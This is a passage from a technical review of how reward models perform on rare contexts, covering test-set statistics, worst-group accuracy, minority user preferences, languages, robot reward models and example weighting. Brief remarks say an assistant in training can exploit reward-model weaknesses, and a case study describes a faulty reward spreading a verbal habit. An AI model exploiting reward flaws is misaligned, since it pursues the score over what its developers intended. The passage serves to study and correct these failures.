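A reward model can also pass every test in a rare context and still sometimes fail there. Suppose a team tests a reward model on 300 pairs of answers about medication doses, and it never prefers the dangerous answer. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the 300 successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, which is 6% after 50 tests.

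These calculations assume that the test pairs are independent. Thirty-six pairs from nine responses to one prompt contain much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts, because a model that handles the prompt badly may get many of them wrong together. Miller gives a corrected standard error that accounts for correlations within each cluster of related questions. On a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error.

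### The lowest of many groups

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 test pairs. On average, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies is about 71% and the highest about 88%. The measured gap is therefore about 17 points, even though the true accuracy is the same in every group.

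For ten equal groups, the expected minimum is roughly 1.54 standard errors below the true accuracy. More test pairs reduce the bias, but slowly.

| Pairs in each group | 95% interval for one group | Expected lowest of ten | Expected best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 71% | 17 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | 76% | 9 points |
| 800 | ±3 points | 78% | 4 points |

Dividing the data into more groups makes the bias in worst-group accuracy worse, because each group has fewer pairs and there are more groups that could score low by chance. Two models' worst-group accuracies are comparable only if both models were tested on the same groups with the same number of pairs in each.

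Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, are too high on average. For the variance between groups, they can calculate the excess exactly:

expected variance of the measured accuracies = true variance + mean squared standard error

In the example with ten equal groups, the true accuracies are identical, but the measured accuracies have an expected standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Subtracting the variance due to sampling noise removes this bias. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, does not remove it, because resampling adds noise of its own. Lum and colleagues derive a correction for both sources of noise. On a well-known income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between demographic groups,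 but the corrected measure did not.

Separate error bars for each group do not solve the problem either, because with ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 40%. A simple correction is to use 99.5% intervals, which widens the margin of error for 50 pairs from 11 points to 16. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

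### Better measurements

The most direct remedy is to collect more test data for the small groups, since a test set doesn't have to match the proportions of the training mixture. A team limited to 2,000 test pairs for ten contexts learns more about the rare ones by using 200 pairs for each context than by drawing a random sample, which would include only eight Polish pairs. It can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting each group's result by its real share.

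Sometimes no more pairs can be collected. Analysts then often drop the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which hides how the model performs on rare contexts. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead estimates the accuracy of all groups with a regression. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, even for groups with fewer than 25 examples. Pooling information across groups relies on the groups resembling one another, so it may overestimate accuracy in a context where the model fails for an unusual reason.

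Using a language model to generate the missing judgements is riskier. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* cites survey research in which population estimates based only on synthetic answers had a bias of 24% to 86%. Correcting the estimates with a small human sample reduced the bias to below 5%.

A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's score if both are run on the same pairs and the difference is analysed pair by pair. Suppose model A ranks 40 of 50 pairs correctly and model B ranks 33, a difference of 14 percentage points. If they were tested on different pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 17 points, which includes zero. If they were tested on the same pairs, and both were right on 32, A alone on eight and B alone on one, the interval would shrink to about plus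 or minus 11 points, which excludes zero. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, and it is available whenever two models tend to get the same pairs wrong.

Once a team has identified its worst group, it should measure that group again on a fresh test set. In the example with ten equal groups, the group that scored 71% would average 80% on new pairs without any change to the model. If the team retrained the model and tested only the new version, it would wrongly credit the retraining with nine points of improvement. Testing both the old and the new model on the fresh pairs avoids this mistake.

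Searching the same data repeatedly for the worst group also causes overfitting during training. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by adding random noise to each comparison their algorithm makes, which limits how much any single example can affect the choice of group.

### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers also use these measures to choose between models. They typically train many versions with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and save copies of each at several points during training. They keep the saved copy that scores best on validation data, which is held out from training. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation data, even if the training method did not use any.

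Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy falls when models are selected without group labels. They compared seven training methods on four datasets, trying 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, averaged over the datasets, when they selected models by worst-group accuracy, but 57.9% when they selected by average accuracy. Group DRO, a method that trains for the worst group directly, fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. The drop was between 10 and 24 points for all seven methods. Ordinary training with models selected by worst-group accuracy therefore beat group DRO with models selected by average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

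Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on a rare group because many versions of a model have nearly the same average but differ widely on that group. With several methods, worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, so developers who watch only the average may stop training too late.

Methods presented as working without group labels often depend on them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods, some of which train without labels, and selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy. The labelled set can be small. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), selection still worked well on two image datasets when the validation set was cut to a twentieth of its original size.

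If the groups are unknown, *Change is Hard* instead uses the accuracy of the worst class, for instance "blond" or "not blond". This does not carry over to preference pairs, where the only classes are "first response wins" and "second response wins" and the order of the responses is arbitrary. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses groups that the model infers. To allow for sampling error, it stops training only when accuracy on the worst inferred group falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best earlier value. With a best value of 80% and 50 examples in that group, a fall to 72% would not stop training.

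Selecting a model by its accuracy on the single worst group becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which presents a collection of image datasets with adjustable groups, found that when group diversity was high, selecting by mean accuracy on the three worst groups led to better worst-group accuracy at test time than selecting by the worst group alone. In one such setting, even average accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy.

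### Slicing production data

After release, developers can also divide real conversations by context and compare how often a behaviour occurs in each. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this helped to find a faulty reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase did not seem alarming at first because a single mention in an answer is harmless.

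The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including a playful one named "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

OpenAI then audited its training rewards by comparing responses to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training, and says that reusing the model's own responses as training examples could reinforce it.

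OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same behavior, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to its coding tool's prompt.

The problem here was a wrong reward in the small Nerdy slice rather than too little training on it. The model learned the behavior that the Nerdy reward reinforced, so more Nerdy examples with the same reward would probably have made the problem worse. Either a wrong reward or too little training can produce an unusual result in a slice, so developers have to inspect the reward before giving the slice more weight. Fixing the Nerdy slice alone would also have been insufficient, because a third of the mentions came from outside it.

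### From accuracy to the trained assistant

Accuracy on preference pairs matters because developers hope it predicts how an assistant will behave after training on the reward model's scores. How well it predicts this behavior depends on how developers use the scores.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes N responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced worse assistants, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants of similar quality.

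More recent experiments also show a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and how much the language model trained with it improves. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried several versions of accuracy, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human judgement, so the exact figures may not hold for people.

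Shang and colleagues explain why some errors do no damage. Training favours responses that score above the assistant's current average for the prompt, so misranking two responses changes little if both score below that average. Errors on responses the assistant almost never writes also have little effect. Some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The assistant was initially more likely to write the mediocre answer, and training stalled on it. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer at −1, training moved straight to the best one.

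One version of accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the losing responses score below the assistant's average score. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on the Nvidia preference data and the results of training. This is less surprising given that all the models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A score that also checked the reward model's reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with the results. Accuracy is also a weak predictor for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they judged responses for particular people, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with results from reinforcement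 learning.

There is some evidence that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicts the quality of the assistant it trains better than its average accuracy does. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same assistant and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy in the weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, had a correlation of up to 0.80 with the votes, higher than that of average accuracy. They suggest that an assistant can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. But with nine models, a 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The 0.80 is also probably too high because it was the highest of many correlations they calculated, just as the lowest measured accuracy among ten groups tends to be too low.

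A reward model's benchmark score may predict the trained assistant's performance even less reliably in rare contexts. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, assistants did significantly worse when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the assistant, even if the reward model had scored well on the benchmark. Developers who care about a rare context therefore also need to test the trained assistant in that context, by having people compare its responses to the same prompts before and after training.

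## Do reward models do worse on contexts they rarely saw?

Reward models often do worse in rare contexts, with some measured gaps exceeding 40 percentage points. The largest gaps are for people whose preferences differ from the majority's. It is harder to tell how much rarity itself contributes, because a rare context may also be more difficult than the common ones, conflict with them, or have noisier labels.

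### Users with uncommon preferences

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models predict the choices of users with common and uncommon preferences. They simulated the users so they could calculate exactly how common each preference was. In their first dataset, Personal-LLM, each prompt has eight responses, and ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten models. The responses with the user's highest and lowest weighted scores form a preference pair. Each of the 100 users had 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs.

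A user's support rate is the percentage of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's pairs. The 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority.

In the second dataset, DSP, each prompt has five responses in different styles, and each of 500 simulated users always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each the literary, entertaining and ordinary styles. The users who prefer one of the last three styles form the minority.

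Zhao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and compared it with three methods that adapt the reward model to the user. VPL and GPO use an extra network to learn a representation of each user. P-RLHF learns a numerical code for each user and adds it to the model's input.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
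|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

With plain training, the gap was 31 points on Personal-LLM and 47 points on DSP. Overall accuracy was still 83.2% and 71.7%.

An accuracy of 31% means that the model applied the majority's opposite preference, because a model that had learned nothing about the minority's preferences would score about 50%. In each DSP pair, the user's favourite style is paired with one of the other four, chosen at random. If a model ranked the styles only by popularity, then for a user who likes literary answers it would be wrong whenever the alternative was academic or business-like, which is half the time. It would be right about half the time when the alternative was one of the two equally rare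 styles. Its accuracy for this user would therefore be about 25%, not far below the measured 31.47%.

Label noise can't explain the gaps, because a fixed rule produced every label. The minority's preferences weren't too hard to learn either, since a model trained further on minority data alone reached 86.67% accuracy for these users on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP. This is neglect as defined earlier, but it comes mainly from conflict between users' preferences. Each minority user on Personal-LLM had as many training pairs as each majority user, but the minority disagreed with the others. If a model copied the choice of a random other user, its accuracy would equal the support rate, so it would fall by one point for each point that support fell. The accuracy of the model with plain training fell by 0.77 points.

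In a preliminary analysis, Zhao and colleagues report that all three personalised methods are less accurate for users with less support. In their results table, P-RLHF narrowed the gap on DSP from 47 points to 9, while VPL and GPO hardly changed it. On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO both did worse for the minority than plain training. Those figures rest on 300 test pairs from 15 users, so each has a margin of error of about six points, or more if a user's pairs tend to be misjudged together. Even so, GPO's accuracy of 34% is clearly below chance.

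Even P-RLHF sometimes assigned a high probability to the majority's preference when the user's differed. One user with literary tastes asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt and preferred an answer in verse. P-RLHF scored the verse 3.77 points below a more restrained answer, which implies a 2% probability that this user would choose the verse.

### The same group with different shares

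To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers have to keep a context the same and change only its share of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, trained a single reward model on both, and varied the ratio between the groups. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and weights each group's accuracy by its share of the users.

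| Ratio of users | Larger group | Smaller group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the smaller group fell by 28 points, yet the weighted average ended slightly higher than it began.

Most of the fall came between 1:1 and 2:1, when the smaller group still made up at least a third of the users, so conflict is a better explanation than rarity, as in the earlier example with a single length parameter. The further decline from 48.8% to 42.0% may be partly chance. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.4 points, which is consistent with 250 test pairs per group, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points.

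Chakraborty and colleagues then trained assistants on such reward models, using three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared each assistant's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Raising the ratio from 1:1 to 10:1 lowered the smaller group's win rate by seven or eight points each time and changed the larger group's by less than a point. Fifty prompts are too few for precise figures, but the direction was the same for all three pairs.

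Their theory also gives conflict a bigger role than rarity. They assume unlimited data and scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and compare the weights in the shared reward model with the best weights for a minority whose share is q:

distance between the two sets of weights ≥ ε(1 − q) / (4D)

D is an upper bound on the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their probabilities of choosing each response are. Shrinking the minority from 20% to 1% raises the lower bound by only 24%, while doubling ε doubles it. If the groups agree, the lower bound is zero regardless of the minority's share.

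Training a separate reward model for each group removes the conflict, so only the amount of data varies. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) ran this experiment on two tasks in *SharedRep-RLHF*. In the first, a small language model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short texts, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups valued correct answers somewhat, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed Socratic explanations. Formulas determined how much each group liked each text.

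Mukherjee and colleagues trained the language models to serve whichever group was worse off according to the reward models, then measured the minority's true score. In a second version, the two reward models shared a layer of features learned from everyone's data.

| Minority's share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
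| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the true scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, less data clearly did harm. With separate reward models, the minority's score fell at every step, from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%. But the score was already 0.135 below what training on the true scores achieved at 20%, and 0.218 below at 1%, so more than half of the shortfall existed before the group became very rare.

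The mathematics task shows no such trend. The minority did worst when its share was 5% and better when it was 1%. The published uncertainties of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain these swings, so something other than the share, perhaps variation between training runs, must have had a larger effect. These scores also measure the trained language model, so they reflect the accuracy of its reward model only indirectly.

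On film reviews, shared features helped the minority at every share of the data tested. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the model with shared features scored 0.687, higher than separate reward models scored at 20%. Both groups cared about length, so the majority's data contained information useful to the minority. On mathematics, shared features helped when the minority's share was 10% or less and did slight harm above that. This fits the theory in the same paper and the earlier calculation with 200 parameters, in which shared features let a small group benefit from the whole dataset.

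A cleaner experiment would measure the reward model's accuracy directly, in a context that the prompt makes obvious. With the Nvidia preference data, for example, researchers could train one model on the full dataset, including all of the roughly 2,430 Chinese pairs, and another on the same data with only a random 180 of those pairs, then test both on the same Chinese pairs. A third model could train on the 180 Chinese pairs and a similarly reduced sample of everything else, which would restore Chinese to its original 6% share. Comparing the second and third models would show whether a small share does harm beyond the effect of having few examples.

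### Languages, dialects and cultures

Languages allow a fairer comparison than most contexts because translators can produce the same test pairs in each one. M-RewardBench is a version of RewardBench in 22 languages besides English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses it to compare automatic evaluators across languages, and reports that professionals translated all of it and people checked the translations. *mR3* (2025), a project to train multilingual reward models, cites two earlier studies as evidence that existing reward models do worse in other languages than in English.

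Because the questions are the same, such a gap can't come from harder questions, but it could still have causes other than the preference data. A language with few preference pairs usually also has less text in the underlying model's earlier training, and *mR3* notes that many language models have trouble producing coherent reasoning in such languages.

M-RewardBench also provides little evidence about the rarest languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, notes that none of M-RewardBench's languages counts as low-resource, and adds Kazakh for that reason. *Relic* (2025) observes that nearly all open reward models are trained on preference data in high-resource languages, but this observation doesn't give each language's share of the data. The Nvidia data are more informative because M-RewardBench includes Polish, which is rare in those data,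 and Hindi and Arabic, which are absent from them.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds several disparities in how reward models perform on African American Language, a variety of English, and looks for a cause in their training data. It identifies the public preference datasets behind each model and estimates how much of the text resembles the dialect. It finds little, and concludes that this "could plausibly contribute" to the disparities. This explanation remains a hypothesis because some of the training data were not public and the study did not train new models with more of the dialect.

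*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also provides some indirect evidence about cultural minorities. It adapts a general reward model to a particular cultural group's preferences and, to save effort, discards every pair on which the general model already agrees with the group. About a half or a third of the pairs remain, so the general model must have ranked between half and two thirds of the original pairs correctly, which is at best moderately better than guessing. Without a measure of how consistent the group's own choices were, we can't tell how much of the remaining pairs a better model could have learned.

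Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, assumes that reward models fail systematically on rare inputs, and proposes that particular groups of neurons specialise in these inputs and receive too little training. The paper also gives an upper limit on the error in rare cases. This limit falls as the number of rare examples grows. The paper contains no proof of the limit and no experiments, so it offers ideas to test but doesn't add to the evidence.

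### Scores by domain

Benchmarks often report a separate score for each type of task. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 20 reward models on long responses. In four of its five domains, the model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. In the reasoning domain, the model compares only two responses, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 70% is therefore closer to chance in reasoning than in the other domains.

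| Reward model | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 55.3% | 73.2% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.9% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 60.2% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 90.2% |

The weakest domain differs between models. The two Skywork models have the same size and base model, but the newer one learned from a much larger collection of curated preferences. It scored 31 points higher than the older one on question answering and 15 points lower on answers from retrieved documents. The test questions were the same for both models, so this looks like strong evidence that training data determine which domains a model scores poorly on.

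The Skywork-V2 figures may be wrong, however. Of the 22 models in the published results, only the two from that family did better on question answering than on retrieved documents, and the table would look much the same if someone had accidentally swapped two columns for them. Even if the figures are right, Huang and colleagues do not report how much of each model's training data came from each domain, so nobody can compare a model's scores with its training shares.

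The reasoning scores have a different explanation. Most of the models that output only a number scored around 70%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can work through a solution before answering, scored 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to this step-by-step reasoning. If so, the gap comes from the type of model and the difficulty of the task, and more mathematics pairs might do little to close it. Difficulty also explains why one model can score very differently on similar tests, as INF-ORM did with 95.1% on the original RewardBench and 76.5% on its harder successor.

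Unusual requests are difficult for reward models in general. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on 1,097 items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles for each prompt, because different users may want different things from the same task. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test covers variety in what users want, but it does not establish how rare each preference was in the models' training data.

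The clearest failure in the long-form tests involved a format that was missing from training. Huang and colleagues took three generative reward models that had learned to choose between two responses and asked them to choose the best of four. Skywork-Critic gave an unusable answer in 68.8% of cases, and the other two did so in 23.3% and 7.9%. When asked to score each response instead, all three gave unusable answers in 47% to 74% of cases. The subject matter was ordinary, so the unfamiliar format must have caused most of the failures.

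### Failures missing from robot data

Reward models for robots take in a video of the robot and a written instruction, and return a score for each moment. Their training videos mostly show success, because failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and developers usually remove them before releasing a dataset. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that this makes the models too optimistic. The data lacks a kind of behaviour, though the tasks themselves may be common.

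The study examined three reward models. ReWind learned from expert demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on estimates of progress through a task. GVL prompts GPT-5 to judge the video, without any training on robot rewards.

In one video, the robot has to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three models keep rising. In another, the robot spills some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from ReWind and GVL still keep rising. The models seem to reward visible progress, a shortcut that goes together with success in expert demonstrations.

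Tian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with human ratings of real robot attempts. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the robot had to pick up and place an object. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and between 52% and 62% for using tools.

This decline doesn't prove that missing failures were the cause, because the tasks became more complex in the same order and the paper doesn't count the failures for each type of task. Missing failures also don't explain GVL well, since GPT-5's general training data probably include many accidents. Tian and colleagues reply that such material can't replace robot failures with human ratings.

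Their better evidence comes from adding examples of failed attempts to GVL's prompt, without changing the model itself. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding images from videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where a robot might grab the wrong object. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment.

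GVL generated these scores itself. The researchers asked it to score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so some of the improvement may reflect knowledge of those particular tasks. Even so, the model could recognise some of the failures once it had seen similar ones, so the videos of those failures must have contained the necessary information.

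### Transfer and model size

Some types of reward model can also do well in a context they never saw in training. Huang and colleagues generated 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by response length, and trained separate reward models on each group. They then tested all the models on long responses. The models that output a number did about equally well whatever length they had trained on, but generative reward models were more accurate if they had trained on longer responses.

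Model size also mattered in an early study by Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. The study used five sets of human preferences, including comparisons of summaries and of answers based on web searches. For each model size, it compared a reward model trained on all five sets with models trained on one set each. Averaged over the five test sets, training on all five sets lowered accuracy by 2.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 2.8 billion. It raised accuracy by 0.7 points at 7 billion and made almost no difference at 13 billion.

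In the larger models, training on a mix of datasets helped most with WebGPT, the smallest dataset. Accuracy on WebGPT rose from 67% to 72% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. But Zeng and colleagues had resampled all five datasets to 40,000 pairs each, repeating WebGPT's 17,106 pairs more than twice on average. Because every dataset had an equal share of the mix, the experiment shows that larger models cope better with varied preferences, but not that they cope better with rare ones.

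Mixing still affected the larger models. Zeng and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. At 13 billion parameters, mixing doubled this error from 0.028 to 0.056 but hardly changed accuracy.

Later results suggest that larger models help in fewer cases. Su and colleagues' mixed reward model had 7 billion parameters but still did worse than a specialist on mathematics, and Verhoeven and colleagues gained little on unseen pairs from a larger model. Chakraborty and colleagues also used a language model with 7 billion parameters, yet accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%. As explained earlier, extra capacity helps only if the model can tell the contexts apart. A model can tell summaries from web searches, but Chakraborty and colleagues' reward model had no information about which group a user belonged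 to.

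## Does giving rare examples more weight help?

Giving rare examples more weight helps when the model must compromise between contexts and training on the average loss has produced a poor compromise. If the model can handle each context separately, the weighting hardly matters. If two contexts need opposite scores from the same parameter, extra weight only moves the errors from one context to the other. Research on image classifiers has found that example weights lose their effect when a large network trains long enough to fit every example. This matters less for reward models, which are usually trained on each pair only once or a few times.

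### Weighting, oversampling and undersampling

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor. It was originally meant to estimate a quantity for one population from a sample of another, as Byrd and Lipton explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). If a context makes up a share p of the training data and developers want it to count as a share t, each of its examples gets the weight t/p.

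In the earlier training set of 98,000 common pairs and 2,000 rare ones, the two groups have equal influence if each common pair has a weight of 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51, and each rare pair has a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so developers can leave the common pairs at 1 and give the rare ones a weight of 49.

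Oversampling reaches the same balance by showing the model each rare pair 49 times as often as each common pair. Undersampling discards 96,000 common pairs at random and trains on the 4,000 pairs that remain. Weighting and oversampling have the same objective, because adding a pair's loss 49 times is the same as multiplying it by 49. Undersampling has that objective only on average, over many random choices of which pairs to keep.

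Weighting and oversampling can still behave differently during training, which works through the data in small batches. With weighting, 72% of batches of 16 pairs would contain nothing from a context with a 2% share, so most updates include no data from it. When a batch contains a single rare pair, that pair has more than three quarters of the batch's total weight. Oversampling puts about eight rare pairs in each batch, so the updates are steadier.

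The optimiser can widen the difference between weighting rare pairs and oversampling them. AdamW, a common choice for reward models, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. If only rare pairs affect a parameter, giving them a weight of 49 multiplies both the gradient and the divisor by 49, so the step stays about the same. Oversampling does speed up learning for that parameter, because it produces more steps.

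### The price in variance

A weighted average is noisier than a plain average of the same number of examples, because it depends heavily on a few of them. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the 98,000 common pairs each get a weight of 1 and the 2,000 rare pairs each get a weight of 49, the sum of the weights is 98,000 + 2,000 × 49 = 196,000. The sum of the squared weights is 98,000 + 2,000 × 49² = 4,900,000. The effective sample size is 196,000² / 4,900,000 = 7,840, so the dataset of 100,000 pairs is about as informative as 7,840 equally weighted ones. Undersampling the common pairs to match the number of rare ones would leave 4,000 pairs.

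When rare pairs and common pairs have equal total influence, the effective sample size can't rise above 8,000, four times the number of rare pairs, however many common pairs developers add. Another 2,000 rare pairs would nearly double the effective sample size, to about 15,400.

Giving rare examples more weight only adds error if the contexts agree. In the earlier case where both contexts share 200 parameters and need the same values, plain training has an excess loss of about 200/(2 × 100,000) = 0.001. Giving the contexts equal influence raises it to roughly 200/(2 × 7,840) = 0.013. A weight of 49 also magnifies labelling mistakes, since one mislabelled rare pair then affects training as much as 49 mislabelled common ones.

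Smaller weights reduce the effective sample size much less. A weight of 7, the square root of 49, raises the rare context's influence from 2% to 12.5% and leaves an effective sample size of 64,000.

### What the weights can and cannot change

In the earlier length example, judges prefer the longer answer 80% of the time in context A and 20% of the time in context B, and the model has one parameter w for length. The table shows the best value of w for different weights on B's pairs, assuming 98,000 pairs from A and 2,000 from B.

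| Weight on B | B's influence | Effective sample size | Best w | Loss in A | Loss in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.501 | 1.289 | 80% | 20% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 64,000 | 0.97 | 0.515 | 1.097 | 80% | 20% |
| 49 | 50% | 7,840 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| 343 | 87.5% | 2,611 | −0.97 | 1.097 | 0.515 | 20% | 80% |

When A and B have equal influence, their effects on w cancel at w = 0. The model then gives both answers the same score, so its accuracy is at chance in both contexts. On a real sample, w would land slightly above or below zero, and it would be mostly luck which context got 80% accuracy and which got 20%. Weighting makes the model less confidently wrong about B, whose loss falls from 1.289 to 0.693, but no weight makes the model accurate in both contexts.

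A model with a separate length parameter for each context reaches 80% in both at any of these weights, because fitting one context doesn't worsen the fit to the other.

The same arithmetic applies to a value function. Suppose common tasks usually earn a reward of 0.6 and a rare task 0.1, and the value function can only give one prediction for all of them. Training on the average over all examples settles at 0.59, which is 0.01 too low for the common tasks and 0.49 too high for the rare one. If the common tasks and the rare task have equal influence, the prediction is 0.35, which is wrong by 0.25 for every task. A value function that can tell the tasks apart predicts 0.6 for the common tasks and 0.1 for the rare one, with or without weights.

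Giving rare examples more weight helps most when one rule would work well in both contexts but training on the original mixture favors another. Suppose a small model can rank answers by either length or content. Length gives the right ranking for 90% of common pairs and 20% of rare ones, while content is right 85% of the time in both contexts. On the original mixture, length is right 88.6% of the time, so the model would learn to use length. If the two contexts had equal weight, length would be right only 55% of the time, and the model would learn to use content instead. Accuracy would then rise from 20% to 85% in the rare context and fall from 90% to 85% in the common one.

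Full balance isn't necessary here. If training picks the rule with the higher weighted accuracy, a weight of 4 is enough to make content the better rule. The effective sample size at that weight is still about 86,000. It therefore makes sense to try several weights and compare accuracy in each context, instead of going straight to the inverse of the shares.

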